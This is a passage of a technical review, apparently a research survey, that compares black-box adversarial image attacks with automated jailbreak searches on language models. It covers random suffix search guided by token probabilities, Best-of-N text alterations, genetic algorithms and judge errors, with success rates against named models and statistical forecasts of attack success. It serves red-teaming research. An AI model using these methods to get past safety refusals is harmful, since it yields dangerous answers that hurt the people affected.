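*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) repeated the test on ImageNet with ε = 4/255, roughly a third of the earlier limit. Square Attack's success rate was 79% on an ordinary ResNet-50, 16% on an adversarially trained one, and about 9% on four large models with the strongest training.

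More queries would probably not have closed the gap. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the budgets of two other attacks, which combine queries with substitute models, success against the trained ResNet-50 rose from 13.8% to 14.1% for one and from 32.7% to 37.8% for the other. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found a similar pattern at ε = 8/255. All but 9 or 10 of their 50 images either fooled a trained ResNet-50 within 100 iterations or had not fooled it by the limit.

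These classifiers were less safe than the failed searches might suggest. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, AutoAttack, a standard test that can use the model's gradients, fooled the same trained ResNet-50 on 44% of images, while Square Attack, which had a limited number of queries, fooled it on 16%. So at least a quarter of the images had adversarial examples that Square Attack did not find.

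Untuned optimisers do even worse on full-size images when the permitted change is small. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran seven population-based methods on all 150,528 components of each image, without tiling. None succeeded on any ImageNet image at ε = 0.01, even with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, although several succeeded on every image at ε = 0.2.

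When the objective had no penalty on perturbation size, almost all the successes came at the first count, which suggests that they were already in the random starting population and that evolution added almost nothing. A mild penalty raised the classical evolutionary algorithm's success at ε = 0.1 from 55% to 90%, so the poor result without a penalty wasn't inevitable. But the ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of only about 20 images.

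The choice of score still matters in newer attacks. An attack that only lowers the correct class's probability can waste queries by raising the probability of one wrong class and then another. Tariolle and Yger let the attack run briefly, picked the wrong class that was most probable at that point, and targeted it for the rest of the run. On an ordinary ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of SimBA, a search that tests one direction at a time, from 43% to 70%. Targeting a random wrong class instead reduced it to 14%. Their method did not help Square Attack with its usual loss, which already tracks the most probable wrong class.

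*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) presents a search that draws thin rotated rectangles on the image. The search adds these strokes until they cover a set area, then replaces them one at a time and keeps the replacements that help. The paper compares it with IMPACT, an evolutionary search over irregular patches, and with the patch version of Sparse-RS. All the classifiers are undefended. One of them, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, the same broad type of network as a language model. The table gives success rates at a nominal 1% of the image area and a limit of 10,000 queries.

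| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ViT-B/16, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT-B/16, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8% | 95.8% | 31.8% | 69.6% |
| IMPACT | 90.0% | 88.4% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| Sparse-RS, patch version | 88.2% | 86.2% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

STROKE applies its area limit to the average over a batch of images, so some images may exceed 1%, and the comparison with fixed-size patches isn't exact. However, this alone is unlikely to explain the large difference for targeted attacks on ViT-B/16.

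### Why images suited the search

The attacker received class scores and could recognise success from the label, without a judge. Commercial systems sometimes returned scores too. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a successful targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some of its classes. The attack used natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from the scores of many randomly changed copies of an image.

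Attacks can work with labels alone, but they need another source of guidance. Boundary Attack, an early example, starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between labels, looking for a smaller alteration. The attacker can measure the size of the alteration without a query and use it as a graded score to improve. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) applies CMA-ES with label-only access and saves enough queries to run 80% more iterations on the same query budget.

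Nearby images also had similar scores, so small gains could accumulate. In all of Tariolle and Yger's SimBA runs, the highest-scoring wrong class on the unaltered image was still the highest-scoring wrong class when the attack chose its target. The problem has many local optima, but an attacker needs only one that works. Zarzecki and Arabas repeated a search that changes one pixel value at a time, using many random seeds, and found many different successful perturbations.

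Finally, the attacker could reduce the number of variables without losing the solutions. At STROKE's 1% setting, each stroke in an untargeted attack covers 24 pixels, so about 21 strokes that don't overlap fill the allowance on a 224-by-224 image. Each stroke needs three numbers for its position and angle, which makes 63 in total, or 126 with random colours, compared with 150,528 pixel values for the whole image. Tiles, squares and strokes all rely on the fact that changing neighbouring pixels together can help the attack, and the attacker knows which pixels are neighbours before sending any queries.

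## How text differs from pixels as a search space

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 and expect the classifier's scores to change only slightly. Text has no equivalent small step, because the smallest substitution replaces a whole token. A language model numbers the tokens in its vocabulary, but the order doesn't reflect meaning, so replacing token 5,000 with token 5,001 may introduce something unrelated.

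This hinders the searcher, because a (1+1) strategy works best when a child's score is usually close to its parent's. Researchers can define a distance between texts using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used such a distance to study system prompts for three ordinary tasks. On two of them, writing financial formulas and operating simulated apps, only very similar prompts had related accuracies. On the third, labelling financial terms, the relationship held over about four times the distance.

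A small change in meaning can also have a large effect. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) describes optimised prompts that do much worse after a slight paraphrase. Attacks can be just as sensitive. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) looks for pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates, then gives them to a language model to help it identify what makes an attack work. An irregular landscape can therefore still be informative, but measuring the success rates takes many attempts per attack.

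### The request has to survive

An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, but someone searching for a jailbreak may change the text completely, as long as the model still answers the original request. This makes the search easier by greatly enlarging the set of solutions. Zhu and colleagues interpret earlier work on prompts for ordinary tasks as evidence of a space "dense with adequate solutions", although harmful requests may be different.

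A mutation can destroy the request. Suppose five of a text's 20 tokens express the request. A random substitution has a 25% chance of changing one of them, so after ten accepted substitutions the chance that all five are intact is 0.75^10, or about 6%. If the judge returns only 1 or 0, the score doesn't reveal this loss, because a refusal and a harmless answer to a garbled request both score 0. A strategy that accepts mutations that tie the current score will therefore drift away from the request while its score stays the same.

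Some scores reward any answer that isn't a refusal, so the easiest way for the search to succeed is to make the request harmless. One precaution is to keep the request fixed and mutate only the text around it, but this rules out every solution that rewords the request.

### Counting the neighbours

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token text has 20 × 99,999, or about 2 million, one-token substitutions. If 200 of these improve the score, 10,000 random tries will find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. If only 20 improve it, the chance of finding none rises to 90%. These figures are for a single step, and a search usually needs several.

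Changing two tokens at once gives far more neighbours, about 1.9 trillion, because there are 190 pairs of positions and about 10 billion pairs of replacements for each.

However, the difficulty of the search depends on the share of neighbours that improve the score, not on their total number. An image has even more neighbours than a prompt, since each of its 150,528 values can change by many different amounts. But on a smooth function, an attacker can bring the share that improve the score close to half by taking tiny steps. A text attacker can't do this, because they can't make a change smaller than a single edit.

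A text attacker can shrink the search space by considering fewer replacement tokens. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did this in a competition to recover secret triggers that made five sabotaged Llama-2 models answer harmful requests. Each trigger was 5 to 15 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, a five-token candidate has 160,000 neighbours that differ by one token. The researchers compared how the five models represented each token internally, which cut the list of replacements to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. For those four, a five-token candidate had at most 305 neighbours left.

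Random search over the shortened lists won the competition. But making the lists required the models' weights, and the organisers supplied a separate model that gave every answer a graded safety score. Someone with only API access to a commercial model has neither the weights nor the scoring model.

### Refusal plateaus

When a model refuses a harmful request, it will probably refuse most slightly altered versions too, in much the same words. The search is then on a plateau, where candidates' scores differ too little for selection to favor any of them.

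Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, faced a similar problem with text classifiers that returned only a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Their attack first swaps random words for synonyms until the label changes. It next restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of texts, then makes the result as close in meaning to the original as possible.

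The attack avoids the plateau by scoring candidates on similarity of meaning, which varies by degree and can be measured without querying the target. The attacker queries the target only to check that the label is still wrong, although one mutation can require about 50 such checks.

On film reviews from the website IMDB, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, an early language model adapted for classification, from 90% to 1.1% while replacing about 3% of the words. Human evaluators gave 96% of a sample of the altered reviews the same label as the originals, so the meaning had mostly survived. The random synonyms had already changed BERT's label, but they replaced about 20% of the words. The later steps reduced the number of replaced words.

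This approach needs a starting point that already fools the target. Swapping in random synonyms can often produce one when the target is a classifier with only two labels, but a language model may refuse every rewording the searcher tries. Someone who already has a jailbreak could use the approach to shorten it or make it more natural, but that is a different task from finding one.

### Random search with token probabilities

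Even when a model refuses, it assigns some probability to starting its answer with a word of agreement. Some APIs reported that probability, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it could serve as a graded score.

Their attack placed each request in a handwritten template, followed by a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, the search changed a few adjacent tokens in the suffix and kept the change if it made the model more likely to agree. It allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts, though one run was usually enough. This is a (1+1) search with sparse mutations, except that it rejects ties.

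The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. In the last column, the search started from a suffix it had found for an easier request.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
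| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |

The template alone never worked on the two Llama models, so a search guided by the judge's verdicts would at first have had no way to tell better prompts from worse ones. Token probabilities gave the search a score to improve while the models were still refusing. On GPT-4o, the template mattered more than the search. The standard template had a 0% success rate, which random search hardly raised, but a template written for GPT-4o reached 72% before any search.

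Even then, the score was imperfect because OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and their probabilities varied between identical queries even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make outputs as predictable as possible. The variation made the search less effective but did not stop it.

Claude did not return token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues reused a suffix they had found on GPT-4. With the template and repeated attempts, the suffix succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to four Claude models, but on none of the requests to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. These figures don't separate the suffix's contribution from the template's.

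The original search would not work on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3.X models because they do not return token probabilities. OpenAI does provide them for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off, so an attacker could still try the search on those models. An attacker could also run it on an open-weight model and hope that the suffix transfers to the deployed model.

API changes have disabled similar attacks before. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on a parameter that let callers adjust the probability of chosen tokens. The attacks stopped working when OpenAI changed the API so that these adjustments no longer affected the reported probabilities.

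### Comparing two noisy candidates

Without token probabilities, a searcher can estimate how well an input works by sending it repeatedly and counting the harmful answers. Suppose the true success rates of two inputs are p₁ and p₂. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the standard approximation for the number of queries per input is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

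| Success rates | Queries per candidate | Comparisons possible with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 2 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 | 11 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 25 |
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | 63 |

In every row, one candidate's success rate is twice the other's, but the difference is much harder to detect when both rates are low. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, the test would take about 235,000 queries per candidate. With token probabilities, a search could detect this difference with one query per candidate, or a few if the probabilities were noisy. Losing token probabilities therefore matters a great deal when a search starts from near-certain refusal.

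A search can tolerate more mistakes than a formal test, so it may need fewer queries. But if one candidate succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%, and the search tries each once, both fail 97% of the time. When exactly one succeeds, it is the better candidate about two-thirds of the time.

Someone who wants only one harmful answer has no reason to run the full comparison, because by the end of it the 1% candidate would have produced about 23 harmful answers and the 2% candidate about 46. Measuring success rates makes more sense when the aim is to find an input that works reliably.

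Searchers can't always reduce the noise by lowering the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists custom temperature values among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support.

Choosing the best of several noisy candidates also exaggerates progress, because the winner has usually been lucky. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect over eight rounds of tests on the system prompt of a mental-health chatbot, where the score was the share of users who came back the next day. The winners' measured gains combined to a 29.4% improvement, but correcting for lucky winners reduced the estimate to 13.2%. Taken individually, only two winners were convincingly better than the existing prompt. Selection still worked, but it had thousands of conversations per round, and for most users the score did not start on a plateau.

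### Finding the judge's mistakes

Unlike an attack on an image classifier, a search for text jailbreaks needs a judge. If the search selects prompts by the judge's scores, it may find errors in the judge instead of weaknesses in the target.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. Among 10,000 random candidates, the judge will approve about ten false successes and one real one. A search that then mutates the approved candidates will spend most of its remaining queries on variations of the false ones.

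*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the evaluator in Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for varied adversarial prompts, began to mark safe answers as unsafe. The search then favoured the prompts that produced those answers. The researchers replaced the evaluator, which scored answers, with one that compared them and was harder to exploit.

Best-of-N uses the judge only to identify successes, not to improve later attempts. But as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out, its many attempts give the judge many chances to approve a harmless answer by mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw several such errors on Claude 2.1, where reaching a 100% success rate took up to 100 restarts. A method that uses the judge's verdicts to improve its attacks, such as GCG-REINFORCE, can also steer them toward the harmless answers that the judge tends to approve.

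*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacks on four open-weight models. On average, the judges agreed with the labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would. The judges may usually do better than this, because the sample contained only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. However, a search that relies on a judge also returns only answers that a judge has marked as harmful, so the low accuracy is relevant to its results.

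Checking those results afterwards is only partly useful. *REPRO* (2026) describes an evolutionary red-teaming system that reached success rates of 100% according to its own judge. Re-scoring the accepted attacks found no false positives, but the paper acknowledges that this check cannot put an upper bound on the share of false successes, because the system's judge had guided the search and selected which attacks to accept. It leaves that share to be measured with a trusted judge that played no part in the search.

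### Phrases and approaches instead of tokens

Tiling makes an image attack easier by changing neighbouring pixels together. The closest equivalent for text is probably changing whole phrases or the prompt's general approach. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods for improving prompts already do something like this. These methods search over coherent instructions rather than all possible token sequences, and the main choices are what to include, how to organise it and which examples to give.

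Suppose a searcher describes a prompt by six such choices, each with ten options. A candidate then has 54 neighbours instead of 2 million. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the searcher could try each neighbour about 185 times, which is nearly enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one.

A language model can also make the changes. It can rewrite a phrase while keeping the text grammatical, and it is less likely than a random token substitution to lose the meaning of the request. Zhu and colleagues tested three ways of using one: independent rewrites guided by past errors, a genetic algorithm, and a team of agents that analysed the errors in more detail. Each method had ten rounds with three candidates per round. All three improved accuracy over the unoptimised model by 5 to 19 percentage points, depending on the task, and their results on each task were within 2 points of each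 other.

This suggests that the choice of search method may matter less once a language model is proposing sensible changes. But the target already got 64% to 71% of the answers right before any optimisation, and the search scored each candidate on many examples. An attacker whose prompts are all refused starts with far less information. This kind of search also uses many queries, since testing 30 prompts on the 500 training examples for the financial-formula task takes 15,000 calls to the target.

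Another disadvantage of larger units, such as phrases or approaches, is that someone has to think of them, whereas an attacker can divide an image into square tiles without knowing anything about the classifier. If none of these phrases or approaches can produce a jailbreak, more queries won't help.

In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments on R2D2, a model trained to resist adversarial suffixes, the choice of template mattered more than the search for a suffix. Their standard template had an 8% success rate, and searching for a suffix raised this to only 12%, even when the search started from a suffix that had worked before. A template with a different structure had a 90% success rate before any search, and random search raised this to 100%.

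## Drawing many outputs without selection

Through an API, a searcher can't change a few words of a model's answer and have the next draw start from the improved version. With the input fixed, the searcher can only send it again and draw another answer. A nearly harmful answer on the 50th draw doesn't make the 51st any more likely to be harmful. Pasting an answer into a new message and asking for a revision changes the input, so it is a search over inputs.

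Repeated drawing without selection is the natural baseline for an evolution strategy. If a (1+1) search finds a jailbreak within 1,000 queries, selection helped only if 1,000 independent attempts would have been less likely to find one.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known version of this baseline, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), also changes the input at random before each attempt. Hughes, Price and colleagues altered the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sent it to the model and had GPT-4o judge the answer. They repeated this until an answer was harmful or the attempts ran out. Each attempt altered the original request afresh, so nothing carried over from one to the next. They tested 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and people reviewed every output the judge flagged.

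With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose optional safety filter was off. Sending each request once, unaltered, worked for 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, in a run that cost $9, and on 41% of requests to Claude.

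These are 2024 models, so the rates are not estimates for current systems. But the experiments also tested why the attack worked, which is still relevant.

Most of the effect came from altering the input. With 500 attempts per request, altering the text succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests across three models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the original text. Alterations could also make up for removing the randomness in the model's own sampling, but how well depended on the model. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

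When resent 100 times each at the normal temperature, the winning inputs produced harmful answers an average of 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N is therefore much better at getting one harmful answer than at finding a fixed input that keeps working.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

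ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The attempts have to differ from one another for this to hold. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that part of their own pipeline had sent the same input 100 times to a model at temperature zero. The 100 draws were nearly identical, although each looked normal on its own. They recommend dividing the number of distinct answers by N and investigating any result well below 1. A low result doesn't always indicate a fault, since a system that blocks a request may return the same message every time.

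The formula also assumes that every request has the same p, but some requests are harder than others almost regardless of the model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

Feng and colleagues therefore let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, p is close to zero for many requests.

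The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral has the same form as before and gives

ASR@N = 1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b).

Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N this is roughly

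ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)]·N^(−a).

The table shows this calculation for a = 0.5 and b = 20, which give an average chance of 2.4%. The third column shows the result if every request had exactly that chance.

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N, chances vary | ASR@N, same chance for all | Average chance per attempt for requests still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 19% | 22% | 1.6% |
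| 100 | 59% | 92% | 0.41% |
| 1,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | 0.049% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

The two success rates diverge because the easy requests succeed first, leaving only the hard ones. After 100 failed attempts at a request, the next is about a sixth as likely to succeed as the first was. Reaching a 90% success rate takes 94 attempts if all requests are equally hard, but nearly 2,000 if their difficulty varies this way. A red team that knows only the average success rate can therefore badly underestimate how many attempts it needs.

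For large N, halving the share of unanswered requests takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is four times as many for a = 0.5 and 16 times for a = 0.25. The share of answered requests therefore grows more slowly when a is smaller. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small a means fast growth, but their formula for the required number of attempts implies the opposite.

The large-N formula is inaccurate for small budgets. In this example it gives 56% instead of 59% at N = 100, and a negative success rate at N = 10. Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2, which here matches the exact values to within 0.1 percentage points.

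### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Feng and colleagues used the Beta formula to build a forecasting method called SABER, published in January 2026. It makes n attempts at every request, counts the successes for each, and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only a to extrapolate:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^a.

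In the worked example, 59% of requests are answered at n = 100, leaving 41% unanswered. Increasing n to 10,000 multiplies the unanswered share by (1/100)^0.5, or a tenth, which reduces it to about 4%. The forecast is therefore 96% answered, which agrees with the exact formula.

The tests of SABER used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with three attacks and two automated judges. From 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler approach, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 percentage points. The main weakness of the simpler approach is that it assigns p = 0 to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts failure for that request however many more attempts are made.

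Random text alterations against GPT-4.1-mini had a true ASR@1000 of 92.6% with one of the judges. The simple approach predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%. SABER's largest error was 6 points, for the same attack and model with the other judge. Its average error rose to only 2.9 points when the researchers fitted it to 40 requests instead of 159.

These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, but the test was fairly easy because the true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in all 12 combinations. The experiment shows little about how well SABER would work on a system that resists most requests, where a forecast would be most valuable.

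Hughes and colleagues had earlier forecast success rates by fitting a curve directly, without a theory of how requests differ. They fitted −log(ASR) = c·N^(−d), where c and d are constants, to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 points. The forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final rates. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, so their curve has the same shape as the large-N Beta formula.

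### Does the growth become exponential?

Both curves are power laws, in which the unanswered share falls by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can produce much faster growth. Their formula for the unanswered share is

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually takes over.

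If the minimum chance is 1%, the exponential term alone divides the unanswered share by ten with every 229 further attempts. Under a power law with a = 0.5, the total number of attempts must grow 100-fold for the same reduction. Halder and colleagues found the exponential pattern when they attacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with optimised prompts, but a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack.

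Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, disputes both laws. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which a particle has to jump over an energy barrier to leave a trap. The chance that one answer is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

up to a maximum of 1. Here α is a barrier that depends on the request, η is a second barrier that changes with each random alteration, and T is the temperature. After averaging over alterations, the logarithm of a request's success chance roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Compared with a Beta distribution, this puts far fewer requests at chances extremely close to zero.

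The model predicts that the exponent of the power law keeps rising with N. Biroli measured the exponent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and up to 10,000 attempts at each. It rose from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. The Beta formula's exponent also rises, approximately as aN/(N + b), so the rise alone doesn't rule that formula out. But a Beta curve that matches the values at 30 and 100 would level off at about 0.6, so the later values count against it.

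The barrier model also forecast better than the Beta formula. Biroli fitted both to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated up to 10,000. The Beta formula's estimates of the unanswered share were typically off by a factor of 1.6 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another, while the barrier model's were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the input, which requires access to the weights, but the barrier model also fitted the results of a smaller run with altered text.

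Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. With P requests, the unanswered share is the average of P terms of the form (1 − p)^N. The term with the smallest p shrinks most slowly, so at large N the hardest request accounts for almost all of the unanswered share, and a single term decays exponentially with N. Biroli tested this explanation by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests. The crossover moved to larger N as the subsets grew, as the explanation predicts.

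Halder and colleagues' theorem can still be correct, because it applies only if a minimum chance exists. The dispute is about whether a crossover in a benchmark shows that such a minimum exists for harmful requests in general. Biroli's subset test shows that a crossover is not enough to establish this, but Biroli did not reanalyse Halder and colleagues' data. A stronger attack would also reach the hardest request in a finite benchmark sooner, which may be why Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with strong attacks on a weak model.

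Judge errors can also produce a crossover. If a judge wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers, every request appears to have at least that chance of success. Biroli's main judge, a small safety model called Granite Guardian, made the crossover on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct appear at about 100 attempts. In a blind check by hand, only 14% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A sample of 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests, all flagged by Granite but not by a second judge, contained 2 harmful ones.

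On those 20 requests, Granite flagged about 1.4% of all answers. At that rate, a request that the tested model never answers harmfully would have a 76% chance of appearing broken within 100 attempts. Under the barrier model, switching to the stricter HarmBench classifier as judge moves the crossover from 100 attempts to about 20,000. The early crossover on the tested model was therefore mostly due to the judge.

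Cruder judges can be even less accurate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent the same harmful requests repeatedly. The measured success rate was 100% when a check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

### Requests that never succeed

Under the Beta distribution, every request has a nonzero chance of success, so ASR@N approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Some experiments cast doubt on this. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on each of three open-weight models, all with a defence that made the model assess the request before answering. The attack never succeeded on 33, 78 and 85 of the requests, respectively.

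To allow for this, they added a share p₀ of requests that can never succeed:

ASR@N = (1 − p₀)·[1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b)].

Even this version did not match the data it was fitted to. At N = 100 it gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9%, while the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues explain that some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others only rarely, which a single Beta distribution cannot represent. They declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts.

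The failure may be partly due to the fitting method, which matched the curve's averages and spread to the data. SABER instead uses the values that make the observed counts most likely. Its best version also starts from the measured ASR@n, so its curve always passes through that point. But it still takes the parameter a from the fitted distribution, and if that distribution has the wrong shape, starting from a measured point hides the problem without fixing it.

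Biroli's longer runs also failed on some requests. The table shows how many had no success according to Granite, the HarmBench classifier, and a rule that counts an answer as harmful only if both judges classify it that way.

| Model and test | Granite | HarmBench classifier | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 400 AdvBench requests, 10,000 attempts | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 400 AdvBench requests, 10,000 attempts | 4 | 25 | 43 |
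| Qwen2.5-3B, 200 HarmBench requests, 1,950 attempts | – | 86 | 135 |

The judges in each row scored the same answers, so whether the 3B model had any unbreakable AdvBench requests depended entirely on the judge. The Beta formula can still predict well when some requests go unanswered. In the last row, with 86 or 135 of the 200 requests unanswered, all the formulas that Biroli compared predicted the unanswered share to within about 10%.

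A request that has never succeeded may still have a small chance of success. If the chance is 0.4% per attempt, 100 attempts all fail 67% of the time, so a run of failures only limits how large the chance can be. In the worked example, 41% of requests have no successes after 100 attempts. If none of them can ever succeed, the forecast for ASR@10,000 is 59%, but under the Beta distribution it is 96%. The first 100 attempts provide little evidence for choosing between these two cases.

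### What an evolution strategy has to beat

A fair comparison needs the best version of repeated drawing. If every query costs the same, sending 100 different alterations once each is usually better than sending one alteration 100 times. Suppose half of all alterations succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. Sending one randomly chosen alteration 100 times succeeds 43% of the time, because the searcher has an even chance of picking one that never works. Sending 100 different alterations once each succeeds 63% of the time.

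Biroli proves that when all queries cost the same, using a fresh alteration for each query is never worse on average than repeating one. Repeating an input can be the better choice if the provider charges less for text it has already processed. In Biroli's calculation for the 3B model, if processing a new input costs as much as generating an answer, the most economical plan is to generate about four answers per alteration.

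If the judge returns only 1 or 0, selection gives a (1+1) search on a single request no advantage over this baseline until the search first succeeds. By then, a searcher who wanted one harmful answer already has it.

Selection can help when the score is graded, but it has to make up for the queries it uses. Suppose a search uses 900 of its 1,000 queries to improve an input and the last 100 to draw answers from the improved input. If each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the improved input must be about ten times as likely to succeed as a random alteration for the search to match 1,000 random alterations without selection. The actual threshold is somewhat lower because some of the first 900 queries may also succeed.

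Better inputs can produce gains of this size. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prefix of example exchanges, which reduced the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. However, the longer input made each query more expensive, and the count of 274 doesn't include the work of making the prefix.

Selection also works better if good inputs resemble each other, so that a small change to one is likely to produce another. The evidence for this is mixed. Hughes and colleagues gave models lists of alterations that had succeeded against them and alterations that had failed, and the models could not identify a difference between the two.

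Biroli did find a pattern in the 3B model's internal activations. A linear formula applied to them explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate between alterations of the same request. Biroli then changed the noise added to the input by less than 2%, in the direction that the formula favoured. This raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.6% to 38% according to Granite, and from 0.7% to 1.8% according to the HarmBench classifier. According to Granite, a random change of the same size had almost no effect. A search could have used this pattern to find better inputs, but only by computing a score from the activations, which a searcher with API-only access cannot see.

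## Mutating prompts and keeping the better one

Researchers have built many evolutionary searches over prompts since 2023, but have only recently compared them with independent attempts at equal cost.

### Random changes to tokens

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes one of the first attacks of this kind. It used a genetic algorithm to look for a universal suffix, one that would work for many different harmful requests. Each suffix began as random tokens, and a mutation replaced one token with another at random.

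The search had access only to the target's text, so it used an embedding model to compute graded scores based on how closely each answer resembled the kind the attacker wanted. Two refusals can get slightly different scores, which lets the search choose between prompts before any of them succeeds. But an answer can also resemble the desired one without containing anything harmful.

To favour suffixes that worked on many requests, the search tried each one on 50 requests chosen at random. A run of 100 generations, with 10, 20 or 30 suffixes in each, therefore took 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries. At a hypothetical $10 per 1,000 queries, the smallest run would cost an affordable $500 but test only 1,000 suffixes.

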